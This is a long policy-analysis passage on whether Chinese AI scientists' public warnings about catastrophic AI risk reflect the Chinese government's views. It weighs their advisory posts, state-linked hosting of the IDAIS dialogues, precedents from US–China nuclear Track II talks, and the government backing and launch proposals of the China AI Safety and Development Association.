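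Under the rules for the first edition, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), each country at the Bletchley summit nominated a representative to an expert advisory panel, and Bengio appointed a group of senior advisers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) lists Zeng as China's representative on the panel. It lists Yao and Zhang as senior advisers, alongside Western academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Yao's and Zhang's roles reflect Bengio's opinion of them and are not evidence of Beijing's. Xue and Fu are not listed as contributors.

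The 2026 edition has the same structure. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) again list Yao and Zhang as senior advisers and include China among the countries that nominated panel members, but do not name those members in the report itself. Zeng was still China's nominee in July 2025, when officials last updated the list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, and he probably kept the seat until publication in February 2026. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI also worked on both editions, but on the writing team, whose members Bengio had the authority to choose.

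The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), published in May 2024, lists Zeng as a member of its panel, so China must have nominated him within about six months of the Bletchley summit. By then he had publicly warned of human extinction more than once. The government could easily have chosen someone else if it had found such views absurd or dangerous.

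Officials may simply have picked Zeng because he was qualified and they didn't mind his views on extinction. He had years of experience on UN expert groups, speaks regularly to foreign audiences, and already sat on the MOST committee. MOST may well have made the choice, since one of its vice ministers had represented China at Bletchley, and it would naturally have turned to an expert it knew. If so, the nomination would show a relaxed attitude in one ministry, but it would be weak evidence of what the leadership thinks.

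Panel members also have a limited job. They give technical feedback on drafts, and the British government expects them to promote the findings in their own countries. Bengio and colleagues state that neither the report nor the panel endorses any policy. Several governments still sent officials. The American nominee in the 2025 edition worked at the Department of Commerce, and Switzerland and Turkey also sent civil servants. China, like Germany and India, chose a researcher. Choosing a researcher gave Beijing a voice in the discussion without attaching an official's name to the report.

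The IDAIS signatories are not the only Chinese experts who advise international bodies on AI. In February 2026 the UN published its candidates for a separate scientific panel on AI. *Candidates for UN's AI panel include two Chinese scientists* (Li, 2026) named the Chinese candidates as Song Haitao of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Wang Jian, a cloud-computing expert. The United Nations' *Panel Members* now lists both as members. The signatories' writings are therefore only part of what Chinese experts tell international bodies about AI.

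### Does an adviser's view belong to the state?

The signatories' posts give some reason to think that their warnings reflect official views. Singer and colleagues explain that academics are among the main conduits for policy ideas in China and often advise senior Party leaders. University presidents are usually Party officials, so a professor at Tsinghua works inside an institution that the Party supervises. The state can also withdraw its advisory posts. Xue and Zeng have issued several warnings since 2023 with no sign that MOST objected, and one might expect a government to drop advisers whose views it rejects.

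But governments keep advisers for many reasons, and Chinese advisers disagree with one another. Sheehan reports that at the 2024 World AI Conference, Yao argued for an urgent shift of research towards safety, while Gao Wen, who has lectured the Politburo on AI, described human-level AI as a distant possibility. The state cannot hold both views, so an advisory post does not by itself show that its holder's views are the state's. If seats in official bodies were the only measure, Gao's view would count for more than Yao's.

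Xue's foreign posts raise a similar problem. He is a non-resident senior fellow of the Brookings Institution and a member of an OECD advisory board, and in August 2025 he began another four-year term on a UN committee of experts on public administration. Nobody concludes from these posts that Brookings, the OECD or the UN shares his beliefs about AI. Tsinghua University's *Xue Lan has been reappointed as a member of the UN Committee* specifies that he serves "in his personal capacity", which rules out that conclusion for the UN. China's political system does demand more conformity from its advisers than Brookings does from its fellows, but the public disagreement between Yao and Gao suggests that it doesn't demand very much on this subject.

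Zeng joined the MOST committee in 2019, four years before he signed the extinction statement, and Xue was chairing it by 2021, two years before he put his name to similar claims. The ministry therefore cannot have meant these appointments as an endorsement of those statements. Xi's letter to Yao came after Yao's warnings but was about education and research. Of all the posts and honours, only Zeng's nomination to the international report both followed his public warnings and concerned the same risks, though the officials who nominated him may have cared more about his experience.

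The rival view, that governments choose advisers for their competence and listen to them only on some matters, fits these facts better. Xue is an expert on regulating new technology, and most of the advice we can trace to him is about that. Yao's expertise is in computer science and teaching, and Xi asked him for more of both. The weakness of this view is that private advice leaves few traces. Xue may have told the premier's office in plain words that AI could lead to extinction, and outsiders would not know. His posts make such a conversation possible, but we can't infer from them whether it took place or how the listeners reacted.

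Signatories with more senior official posts don't necessarily give stronger warnings. Yao has made the bluntest predictions but has no known duty to advise the government. Xue has the best official access, but in Washington he spoke mainly about regulation and cooperation. Zeng is an exception, with both an official advisory post and a long record of talking about extinction. Still, combining Yao's words with Xue's access, as if they belonged to one person, makes the scientists look closer to power than any one of them is.

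The ranking below is a judgement based only on the signatories' posts. Xue ranks above Zeng because he chairs the committee on which Zeng sits and also advises the cabinet, though Zeng's nomination makes the ranking close. Fu ranks above Yao because a career in government is a better guide to official thinking than a letter about teaching.

| Rank | Closest tie to the Party-state | Duty to advise the government | Known advice or drafting on AI | Support for the inference |
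|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Xue Lan | State Council counsellor; chair of the MOST committee | Yes | 2021 ethical norms; 2024 paper on global public goods | Moderate: officials hear him, but perhaps not on extinction |
| 2. Zeng Yi | Member of the MOST committee; China's nominee to the international report | Yes, through the committee | Feedback on the international report; outline of a frontier-risk report | Moderate: Beijing nominated him after he had warned of extinction |
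| 3. Fu Ying | Former vice foreign minister | None known | 2019 AI principles | Weak: she probably knows what officials will accept |
| 4. Andrew Yao | Public letter from Xi | None known | No advice to the Chinese government on record | Weak: Xi praised his teaching and research |
| 5. Zhang Ya-Qin | No government post on record | None known | No advice to the Chinese government on record | Very weak: his standing comes from industry and science |

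## Whether state-linked hosting of dialogues implies official approval

The signatories' warnings can be connected with Beijing through the events where they speak, as well as through the posts they hold. Two of the IDAIS meetings took place in China, each with a Chinese research institute as partner. Yao made his starkest prediction at WAIC, a conference that the Chinese state organises. But even a government as controlling as China's may allow such events without agreeing with the speakers.

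Prominent meetings with foreign scientists in Beijing generally don't happen against the authorities' wishes. But officials may let an event go ahead because they agree with its message, because the message doesn't bother them, or because they want the event for some other reason, and the venue doesn't show which reason applies.

### The hosts and their ties to the state

The Safe AI Forum, the non-profit that runs IDAIS, held the March 2024 meeting with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. According to IDAIS, it partnered with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute for the meeting of 22–25 July 2025. Singer and colleagues describe the Beijing academy as a government-backed research centre. The science ministry and the Beijing city government supported the academy's founding in 2018. I-AIIG, Tsinghua's institute for AI governance, lists both hosts among the founders of CnAISDA, the association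 that represents China in talks with foreign safety institutes.

Scientists who were already worried about AI also found venues for the Shanghai and Beijing meetings through their own institutions. Yao heads the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which bears his given name, so anyone who counts his signature and the Shanghai venue as two separate signs of official concern is counting him twice. In Beijing, the academy's founding chairman, Zhang HongJiang, had signed the first IDAIS statement five months before the academy helped to host the second meeting.

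IDAIS describes the people who gathered in Shanghai as leading AI scientists. Among the Chinese signatories there, the two researchers from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which is under the industry ministry, came closest to being serving officials. In Beijing, the closest was Fu Ying, who had retired from government. Officials may have sat in on either meeting without signing anything, but the nuclear talks discussed below suggest that their presence would do little to settle whether the state approved of the statements.

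Tsinghua has the most formal links to the Party. It is a public university, and by law its president works under the leadership of its Party committee. Singer and colleagues observe that research directions at such universities follow national objectives. But Tsinghua also routinely receives foreign scientists. Singer and colleagues note that it has looked abroad since its founding, which owed much to American educators, and that it has extensive foreign partnerships.

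Tsinghua also co-hosts meetings outside China. I-AIIG's *Global AI Safety Closed-Door Workshop Successfully Held in Geneva* (2025) describes a workshop on advanced AI that the institute ran in July 2025 with the universities of Geneva and Zurich and a standards body. More than twenty scholars and experts attended, and CAICT was one of the participating institutions. Although both Swiss universities are public, a Swiss newspaper would hardly have reported the workshop as a sign of the Swiss government's views.

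WAIC is much closer to the state than any of these institutes. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a recap of that year's conference, notes its strong political backing and the opening remarks by Premier Li Qiang. Xi spoke there in July 2026. But WAIC is also a trade fair, with workshops and side events run by different organisers. Concordia AI organised the July 2024 conference's forum on frontier AI safety, which brought together Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi, Yoshua Bengio and Zhou Bowen, the director of the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. Gao Wen, who doesn't share Yao's sense of urgency, was a guest at the same forum, so the state's backing for WAIC can't mean that it agrees with every speaker.

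Government offices sometimes host events at WAIC in their own name. According to the Shanghai Municipal People's Government's *AI visionaries converge in Shanghai to chart the future of innovation* (2025), the city's Foreign Affairs Office hosted a roundtable on China's "pivotal role" in the global AI landscape on 27 July 2025. The state-run China Daily organised it, and the guests included executives from the AI companies SenseTime, Wenge and Laiye. The scientists' meeting on AI systems that deceive their makers had ended two days earlier, and its Chinese partner was a research institute. One roundtable proves little, but it is an example of the kind of event that a government office is willing to host in its own name.

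A state-linked host is very weak evidence of official views on AI risk, because nearly every Chinese institution that could receive a group of famous foreign scientists is a public university, a state-backed laboratory or a body with official sponsors. The Party's constitution calls for a Party branch in any workplace with at least three Party members, including research institutes. A meeting in China on cancer or crop yields would also have had a state-linked host.

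### What Chinese approval rules certify

Under China's Law on the Administration of Activities of Overseas NGOs, in force since January 2017, a foreign non-profit that wants to hold an event in Beijing must either register an office or work with a Chinese partner. Registering an office requires a Chinese government department or an authorised body as its supervisor. Without an office, the non-profit can carry out "temporary activities" with a partner such as a state body, a public institution or a registered social organisation.

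The Chinese partner does most of the paperwork for a temporary activity. It must obtain any approvals required in its sector and notify the police at least 15 days before the activity begins, giving details such as its purpose, place, duration and funding. The law forbids foreign groups from endangering national security or engaging in political activities. Exchanges between foreign and Chinese universities or scientific institutes can fall under separate rules, but those also make the Chinese side responsible. Public universities and research institutes generally need their supervising body's permission for international conferences, and their staff need approval for official trips abroad.

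If the NGO law applied to the IDAIS meetings, it was the Beijing academy and the Qi Zhi Institute that had to seek approval. They would have vouched for the event and accepted the blame if it went wrong. An official who approves such a request judges that the meeting is lawful, the host is reliable, and nobody higher up is likely to object. This is mostly a guess about how superiors will react, and a cautious official can make it without any opinion on whether AI will escape human control.

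Officials approve a conference before it takes place, but the participants write an IDAIS statement at the meeting. Nobody could have approved the wording of the Beijing statement in advance unless the organisers had already drafted it. But any official who looked up the series before March 2024 would have found the Oxford statement, so the authorities probably knew roughly what to expect in Beijing, and almost certainly did by the Shanghai meeting. Their permission therefore probably covered the general message, but not each demand.

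The officials who handled the requests may not have been senior. An application for a meeting on AI *anquan* would also have looked orthodox, since the Party uses the same word for its own policy.

### Permission, endorsement and instruction

Foreign observers can interpret state-linked hosting in at least three ways. The authorities may have permitted the meetings because they saw no reason to stop them. They may have endorsed the message and been glad to help spread it. Or they may have instructed the scientists to tell foreigners something that Beijing preferred not to say officially.

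Official instruction is the explanation hardest to reconcile with the statements. If officials had written them, they would probably resemble Chinese diplomacy, as the learned societies' initiative of April 2026 did. But some of the IDAIS demands, such as mandatory shutdowns, would burden Chinese companies, and it's hard to see why Beijing would write them into the statements. Officials may well have encouraged the scientists to take part in international talks without telling them what to say.

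The hosting is consistent with official endorsement, but officials who wanted to spread the message had stronger ways to do so than providing a venue. A minister could have welcomed the statement, or a ministry could have put its own name on the invitation, as the Foreign Affairs Office did for its roundtable. The absence of such gestures is only slight evidence against endorsement, because a government that shares a fear may stay quiet about it for diplomatic reasons.

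Officials had good reasons to allow these meetings whatever they thought of the message. The most obvious is to keep a seat in international talks on AI. Singer and colleagues think the government backs CnAISDA mainly because it wants to take part in global discussions, and the same wish would also explain a relaxed attitude to IDAIS. The Shanghai meeting brought Geoffrey Hinton and other well-known scientists to the city in the week of WAIC, and China announced an action plan for governing AI worldwide the day after the meeting ended. An official who dismissed the risk of human extinction would still have been pleased to see Hinton in Shanghai that week.

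China can also learn from these dialogues. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan 2026) describes technical research on frontier AI safety as having deep roots in America but being relatively new in China. Meeting foreign specialists is an easy way to catch up, including on methods that help regulators with more ordinary problems.

Even top leaders' motives are hard to separate. After Xi's speech at WAIC, a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, could not tell whether reports that Beijing might restrict access to Chinese open-source models reflected real concern about misaligned AI or worry about Chinese know-how leaking abroad. If an expert can't identify the motive for a possible state policy, a state-linked venue won't reveal the motive for hosting a conference either.

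### How much a venue can tell us

A calculation with invented numbers makes the point clearer. Suppose officials might oppose, tolerate or endorse the scientists' message, and we start with no idea which is true, so each has a probability of one in three. Suppose also that officials would let the meeting go ahead 5 per cent of the time if they opposed the message, 60 per cent if they tolerated it and 90 per cent if they endorsed it. Then we learn that the meeting took place.

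We update the starting probabilities by multiplying each one by the chance that the meeting would be held in that case, then rescaling the results to add up to 100 per cent.

| Officials' attitude | Starting probability | Chance that the meeting goes ahead | Probability once it has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose | 33% | 5% | 3% |
| Tolerate | 33% | 60% | 39% |
| Endorse | 33% | 90% | 58% |

The probability of endorsement has risen from 33 to 58 per cent, mostly because opposition now looks very unlikely. The odds of endorsement against tolerance have moved only from 1:1 to 1.5:1, because both kinds of official would usually let the meeting happen.

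The 58 per cent also depends heavily on the starting probabilities. Someone who thinks that governments tolerate far more speech than they endorse might begin with 20 per cent for opposition, 70 for tolerance and 10 for endorsement. News of the meeting would then raise tolerance to 81 per cent and endorsement to only 17. The two observers still disagree about what Beijing probably thinks, even though they weigh the same evidence in the same way.

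The second meeting is weaker evidence of official approval than the first. If the Shanghai meeting were completely independent of the Beijing one, it would multiply the odds of approval by 1.5 again. But officials in Shanghai knew that a similar meeting had gone ahead in the capital sixteen months earlier without causing trouble, and they could follow that precedent without forming a view of their own.

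To tell endorsement from tolerance, we need events that are likely in one case and rare in the other. One example would be a serving minister reading out the scientists' statement with approval. If officials who endorse the message would do this 30 per cent of the time and officials who merely tolerate it 1 per cent of the time (these numbers are also invented), one such speech would shift even odds to 30 to 1 in favour of endorsement, making it stronger evidence than any amount of state-linked hosting.

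### What the nuclear dialogues found

Past meetings on nuclear weapons provide evidence of how far Chinese participants in such dialogues speak for their government. A Track II dialogue is a meeting of non-officials from different countries on a matter of state policy. A Track 1.5 dialogue also includes officials attending in a private capacity. Roberts (2020), in *Taking Stock*, a collection of papers by American and Chinese participants, counts 22 such meetings on nuclear policy between 2004 and 2019, half in Beijing and half in Hawaii. The Pentagon spent about $5 million on them.

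In one of the papers in that collection, Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese major general, insists that participants "represented neither their government nor the organizations with which they were affiliated". Yet her own list of the Chinese team includes people whose jobs depended on not contradicting the government in front of Americans: serving officers from the military's general staff and its nuclear missile force, diplomats, and scientists from the nuclear weapons programme.

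Chinese participants told the Americans that they held regular coordination sessions before the meetings, according to Wheeler's (2014) *Track 1.5/2 Security Dialogues with China*, a review for the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research centre that works for the Pentagon. Wheeler treats official review of prepared remarks as a normal Chinese practice, though he admits that Americans did not know how the Party controlled participation beyond such routines. One of the main Chinese organisers was the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association. When it opened in 2001, a vice-premier said its task was to convey China's "principled stance and policy" to the outside world.

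The nuclear dialogues at first produced only official positions. Santoro and Gromoll (2020) reviewed them for the Pacific Forum, an American institute that ran many of the meetings. In *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China*, the two recall that the Chinese arrived with "stilted, pre-cooked talking points" and spoke more freely only after three to five years of repeated contact. From the late 2000s, members of the Chinese delegations regularly disagreed with one another in front of the Americans.

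The hosts and the state's supervision stayed much the same throughout, but the speakers went from reciting the official line to arguing about it. An outsider who knew only that state-linked bodies had organised the meetings could not have predicted which kind of speech to expect. Even the Americans in the room had trouble interpreting what they heard. Wheeler thinks it difficult, "perhaps impossible", to judge how far the disagreements mirrored the debate inside the Chinese government, and he warns that it takes time to find out whether a remark anticipates a change of policy or is only a personal view.

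The question of official talks was a good test of whether participants' views matched the government's. Washington wanted to move from unofficial meetings to regular government talks on nuclear weapons. According to Santoro and Gromoll, many Chinese participants said after a friendly summit in 2013 that they would recommend this to Beijing, and several openly supported it by the mid-2010s, but Beijing kept refusing. One Chinese participant told the Americans that the government "was not listening to us", meaning the experts. Some Chinese participants began to argue that official talks were unnecessary because the unofficial ones were going so well.

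In the closest precedent for the IDAIS meetings, Chinese experts with far better military connections than Andrew Yao's spent years using state-supervised meetings to support a policy that the state did not adopt. The government allowed them to express these views for at least as long as it refused to act on them, which gives reason to doubt that a Beijing venue signals official agreement.

Participants could also mislead foreigners when they followed the official line. *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues* (Santoro 2022) records Chinese experts saying that Beijing was committed to keeping its arsenal at a minimum level. From 2021, public evidence pointed to a rapid nuclear build-up, including more than 100 new missile silos. The experts may not have known about the build-up in advance, or the policy may have changed after they spoke. In either case, Americans who had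 relied on their assurances to predict Chinese policy would have been wrong.

Near the end of the series, the Chinese side did not host the Beijing meetings planned for 2018 and 2019, and no officers from the missile force came to Hawaii in May 2019. Santoro and Gromoll were unsure why the officers stayed away. They mention American sanctions and problems with customs and immigration, but they also feared that relations were getting worse. Hosting seems to have followed US–China relations more closely than Beijing's views on nuclear risk. If IDAIS stopped meeting in China, it would be just as hard to tell whether officials had turned against its message or only against Americans.

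None of these reviewers thinks the meetings were a waste of time. Wheeler values them for exposing misunderstandings over terms, and he reports one case in which they may have influenced the government. Chinese participants said that work on a joint glossary of nuclear terms had helped persuade China to lead a similar project among the five recognised nuclear powers. But Santoro concludes that the question of whether participants changed decision-makers' thinking is "most certainly unanswerable".

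The comparison with AI has limits because the nuclear meetings were confidential, whereas IDAIS publishes its conclusions in Chinese and English under the signatories' names. Officials who tolerate frank talk in private may not tolerate it in print. The IDAIS signatories also go well beyond the government's position in public, which the nuclear experts rarely did. These differences make the AI scientists' freedom to speak more impressive, but they don't mean that the government is any closer to sharing their views.

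### Limits on what scientists can say

China Media Project argues that the scientists' freedom is narrower than Western researchers assume. It says the Party wants AI as a source of national strength and keeps its political goals central, which seriously constrains individual scientists and companies. The same people and firms can discuss catastrophic risk abroad and also help to enforce political control in China. Zhipu, for example, regularly sends representatives to international meetings on AI safety, but its chatbot denied that Taiwan has had a democratisation process. Two scientists who had written about international AI safety with Singer and Sheehan also contributed to the CAC's standards on content.

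These examples are weak evidence that the scientists would say something different about extinction if they were free to. Scientists who warn that machines may escape human control are not criticising China's leaders, and the Party's known sensitivities concern other subjects. In 2013 Chinese lecturers reported being told to avoid seven subjects in class, including press freedom, judicial independence and the Party's past mistakes.

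Other catastrophic risks would be much harder to raise. China Media Project cites the AI safety strategist Benjamin Hilton, who counts as a catastrophic risk the danger that AI will help authoritarian regimes manipulate information and shape public opinion. The Red Lines call mentioned human rights only in general terms. It is hard to imagine Tsinghua hosting a conference on how the Chinese government might misuse AI. Censorship may therefore affect which dangers Chinese scientists emphasise, even if they are sincere about the ones they discuss.

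A natural reply to China Media Project is that if the Party controls speech tightly, what it lets prominent people say year after year is informative. The stricter we think the censors are, the more strongly a permitted event should suggest endorsement. In the invented example, suppose officials who merely tolerate the message are strict about contacts with foreigners, and so would let the meeting go ahead only 20 per cent of the time instead of 60. The meeting would then move the odds of endorsement against tolerance from 1:1 to 4.5:1.

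If the state tightly controls what Chinese scientists say, the statements it permits reveal something about its position. But the public disagreement between Yao and Gao, and the Chinese signatures on the Red Lines call, suggest that control over this subject is fairly loose. In the example above, the right figure is probably closer to 60 per cent than 20, so the meetings are good evidence that the state tolerates what the scientists say but poor evidence that it endorses it.

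Sheehan's 2026 article gives a different reason to pay attention to dialogue. He argues that talks often make it clear whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk and worked on safeguards. He adds that this doesn't guarantee action and is useful only alongside a clear-eyed analysis of the other side's interests. He is mainly discussing talks between governments, but the argument also applies to the IDAIS meetings. Foreign scientists who spent four days in Shanghai discussing deceptive AI with their Chinese colleagues could judge how well those colleagues understood the problem, but they would have learned much less about whether anyone in the Politburo understood it.

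## The China AI Safety and Development Association and its government backing

Scientists at the IDAIS meetings speak only for themselves, but in February 2025 some of them launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which claims to represent China. It presents itself abroad as the counterpart of the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other governments began to set up in late 2023. It is the closest thing to a formal link between the scientists and the Party-state. If the government does back it, officials have not only permitted the warnings but also given some of the people who issue them a role in Chinese diplomacy, though they could do so without sharing the scientists' fears.

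### From a panel in Beijing to a launch in Paris

Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes at the Bletchley summit. Singer and colleagues, whose Carnegie study of June 2025 is the fullest account of CnAISDA's origins, found no sign before June 2024 that China would follow. That month, during a safety panel at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's conference, several Chinese speakers welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute in response to comments by the American physicist Max Tegmark. When the Party called for oversight of AI *anquan* in July, some observers concluded that the leadership might want an institute too.

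Several groups then tried to become that institute. New organisations appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites claiming to represent a Chinese institute. Zeng Yi, who later led Beijing's municipal institute, had announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June. In a speech at the United Nations in September, he showed a slide that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" as a rough equivalent of the foreign institutes. This is a literal translation of CnAISDA's Chinese name, so at least the name was in use about five months before the launch.

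In November 2024 the US Commerce Department convened the first meeting of an international network of safety institutes. China was not among the ten initial members, although individual Chinese experts joined some sessions. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) records private speculation that the Chinese bureaucracy may have moved too slowly, that the organisers may have wanted only like-minded partners, or that Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited.

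CnAISDA debuted on 11 February 2025, at an official side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. MIRI's July memo misdates the debut to June 2025, possibly because the Carnegie study appeared that month. Xue's institute at Tsinghua (I-AIIG) and Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute organised the Paris event. Xue chaired it and Yao gave a keynote. CnAISDA's concern about AI is therefore not independent confirmation of theirs.

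### A network without staff

CnAISDA has eight founding members, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) sorts into three groups. Tsinghua, Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation are universities or research institutes. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Lab and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute are state-backed laboratories. The last two, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), are think tanks under the industry ministry. Zeng's Beijing institute and a similar body in Shanghai are not members, though CnAISDA's website features Zeng.

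CCID is unlike the other members. Singer and colleagues note that it had played little part in international discussions of AI. It coordinates more than twenty industry bodies, including the semiconductor association, and also works for the military industry. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support, or that it may represent the development side of Chinese AI to balance the members who worry about safety.

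When Fu Ying was asked in Paris why China had no AI safety institute, she answered that China had chosen a network so that everyone could participate and share information, according to CISS's *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025). Singer and colleagues instead say that a coalition spared the government from choosing among rival institutions. Both explanations may be true. Canada, France and India had also built their institutes out of existing organisations, so China's use of a network doesn't by itself suggest a lack of commitment.

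CnAISDA's lack of resources is more revealing. Britain's institute started with £50 million a year and over 100 full-time staff. In June 2025, Singer and colleagues found no sign that CnAISDA had its own staff, research teams or budget, and its website existed only in English. That October, the same three researchers wrote in AI Frontiers that this had not changed.

CnAISDA also isn't responsible for testing models for dangerous abilities, which is the British institute's main domestic job. Three CnAISDA members, CAICT, the Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing academy, do evaluate models. Their tests cover risks ranging from outputs that might harm China's national image to advice on making dangerous chemicals. But they began this work before CnAISDA existed and would presumably continue without it.

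The lack of a Chinese-language website is a small detail, but an organisation that wanted to change how Chinese companies behave would normally address them in Chinese. However, Concordia AI found extensive coverage of CnAISDA's launch in Chinese state media, so nobody was hiding the organisation from the Chinese public.

### The evidence of government backing

At first the claim of official support came only from people involved in the project. Fu (2025), in *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, wrote that the network was "established with government support" and equivalent to other countries' institutes. I-AIIG's *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025) described the support in almost the same words and added that CnAISDA represents "the Chinese side" in dealings with foreign institutes. The director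 of an industry ministry laboratory spoke at the launch.

These claims were credible even before any official confirmed them. Fu, a retired diplomat, knew what it meant to speak for China, and a vice-premier was attending the summit as Xi's special representative. Inventing a mandate in those circumstances would have been extremely reckless.

Huo Fupeng heads a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency. At WAIC in July 2025, he said that several institutions had established CnAISDA "with the support of the government", which Concordia AI describes as the first public confirmation by an official. Shanghai's executive vice mayor opened the same session. The state broadcaster also aired a live programme on CnAISDA's forum, CGTN's *Live* (2025). A speech by the head of one centre has much less authority than a ministry decision, but it leaves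 little doubt that some form of government support exists.

Nobody has publicly explained what the support consists of. It could be money, an instruction to officials to cooperate, or just approval to use China's name. DigiChina found no clear indication that CnAISDA was a formal government office. Singer and colleagues call its status "deliberately ambiguous", and neither source cites a founding decree.

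It is also uncertain which department sponsors CnAISDA. About a month before Huo spoke, Singer and colleagues suggested that it might be the NDRC, and his appearance makes that more plausible. If they are right, CnAISDA's sponsor is an agency concerned mainly with economic growth, while the CAC has the power to keep a model off the market. In July 2026 the NDRC and other departments issued a plan for international cooperation on AI. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026), the plan's measures include increasing the supply of data, improving access to computing power and promoting open-source development. An agency with these goals would want a Chinese presence at foreign safety meetings whether or not it feared that AI could cause human extinction.

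China's leaders have backed another AI body much more explicitly. KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026, and that Xi called it an important milestone the next day. The comparison is slightly unfair, because an organisation of 29 countries needs an agreement and a network of Chinese institutes doesn't. Still, a minister could have published a notice establishing CnAISDA and defining its duties. Without such a notice, the government can benefit from CnAISDA's work abroad and disown anything awkward its members say.

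### "Catastrophic or existential risks"

At its launch, CnAISDA presented six proposals, which Singer and colleagues reprint in English and Chinese. In the third, the founders call for scientists and governments to agree on red lines, and on thresholds that would give early warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humans" from AI. An organisation that has government support and claims to represent China thus used the scientists' most alarming language. This is stronger evidence of official attitudes than any IDAIS statement, although Yao's and Xue's institutes organised the event and no government body has adopted the text.

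The Chinese version also refers to catastrophic and existential risks, so the founders did not soften the warning for domestic readers. However, it asks only for early warning of such systems and does not mention thresholds. The difference would matter in practice, because a threshold commits people in advance to reacting at a set point, but it may just be loose translation.

The proposals are milder than the statements Yao and Xue had signed as individuals. Yao had asked at Oxford for a fixed share of research budgets to go to safety, while the launch document only encourages countries to invest more in safety research. In the boldest passage, the founders want the international community to be able to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models", but they don't specify who would do this or by what authority. Other proposals concern terrorism, disinformation and help for developing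 countries, which all fit easily into Chinese diplomacy.

When the scientists worked under China's name, they kept the warning but dropped most of the obligations. We would expect this if officials didn't mind alarming language but were reluctant to burden Chinese developers. We would also expect it of any document that eight institutions had to accept.

The association's name differs in a similar way, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. Singer and colleagues think this may reflect an effort to stress safety to foreigners while keeping development as the main focus at home. Likewise, the opening paragraph of the launch document refers to cooperation on "AI safety and governance" in English and "AI development and safety governance" in Chinese.

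However, the organisers don't seem to have been very careful about the distinction. I-AIIG's English report on the launch puts development first in its headline and safety first in its final paragraph. DigiChina also points out that balancing development and *anquan* is one of Xi's core messages, so it's unsurprising that a Chinese institution has both in its name. The word order is a fair clue to how the founders wanted foreigners to see CnAISDA, but weak evidence of how worried anybody was.

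### Why the government would support it

Singer and colleagues conclude that the government's backing "likely stems primarily from aspirations for global participation". Their study draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media and Party documents, but much of the argument rests on how CnAISDA works. Its founders launched it abroad, assigned it to talk to foreigners and gave it no power over Chinese companies. Meanwhile, the leadership was urging faster development after the success of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025. China also had an obvious motive to seek participation because it had been absent from the San Francisco meeting.

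This explanation accounts less well for CnAISDA's emphasis on catastrophe, because China didn't need to mention existential risk to take part in international discussions. When France and India announced their institutes in January 2025, neither discussed the possibility that advanced AI might be difficult to control, and the new American administration was losing interest in the subject. CnAISDA's founders still returned to the catastrophic risks that had motivated the first institutes. But Yao and Xue had been warning about those risks since 2023, and officials only had to let them continue. The emphasis on catastrophe is therefore good evidence of the founders' beliefs but much weaker evidence of the government's reasons for supporting them.

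Singer and colleagues argue that the CnAISDA group may also be affecting the leadership's thinking, and they point to two events that followed the launch. In March 2025 China's ambassador in Washington said that AI could open "Pandora's box". In April the Politburo held a study session on AI, and the official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response.

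The timing is suggestive but doesn't show that CnAISDA caused either statement. Ding Xuexiang, one of China's top seven leaders, warned against reckless AI competition at Davos in January, three weeks before the launch. Zheng Nanning, the expert who briefed the Politburo in April, came from Xi'an Jiaotong University, which is not among CnAISDA's founding members. Leaders who were already interested in AI risk may also have chosen to support an organisation that dealt with it. Singer and colleagues describe the group as a minority within a Chinese policy debate that is still mostly about development.

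They also proposed using WAIC in July 2025 as a test, by watching how seriously top leaders engaged with frontier safety there and whether concrete commitments followed.

### The companies' safety commitments

The most concrete result of that conference was a revised set of promises by Chinese companies. The original, the *anquan* pledge of December 2024, predates CnAISDA. It came from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which is guided by the industry ministry and works closely with CAICT. The 17 signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu.

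The companies made six promises:

- to give resources to dedicated safety teams
- to test their models, for example by having people attack them to find weaknesses
- to strengthen data security
- to protect their software and hardware infrastructure
- to be more transparent and allow outside oversight
- to advance research on frontier safety, especially for AI agents and robots

The dispute over *anquan* recurs here, over whether the companies had catastrophic risks or political censorship in mind. CAICT's follow-up offers some support for the first interpretation. CAICT asked the companies to report on their safety teams and evaluation data by 15 March 2025 and referred them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies for managing severe risks. Concordia AI regards this as a sign of serious intent, but also notes that the commitments put less emphasis on thresholds for critical risks than the international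 ones from the Seoul summit of May 2024, which three Chinese firms had signed.

CnAISDA released the revised version at WAIC. According to Concordia AI, the first five promises stayed the same. The sixth became broader, adding language on preventing risks in "frontier fields" and assessing misuse in high-risk situations, but it no longer mentioned agents or robots and did not define the frontier risks. In a new seventh promise, the companies committed to international dialogue on safety. CAICT and the alliance also published 43 common practices for carrying out the original six promises, but Concordia AI found these practices too generic to show what any individual company was doing.

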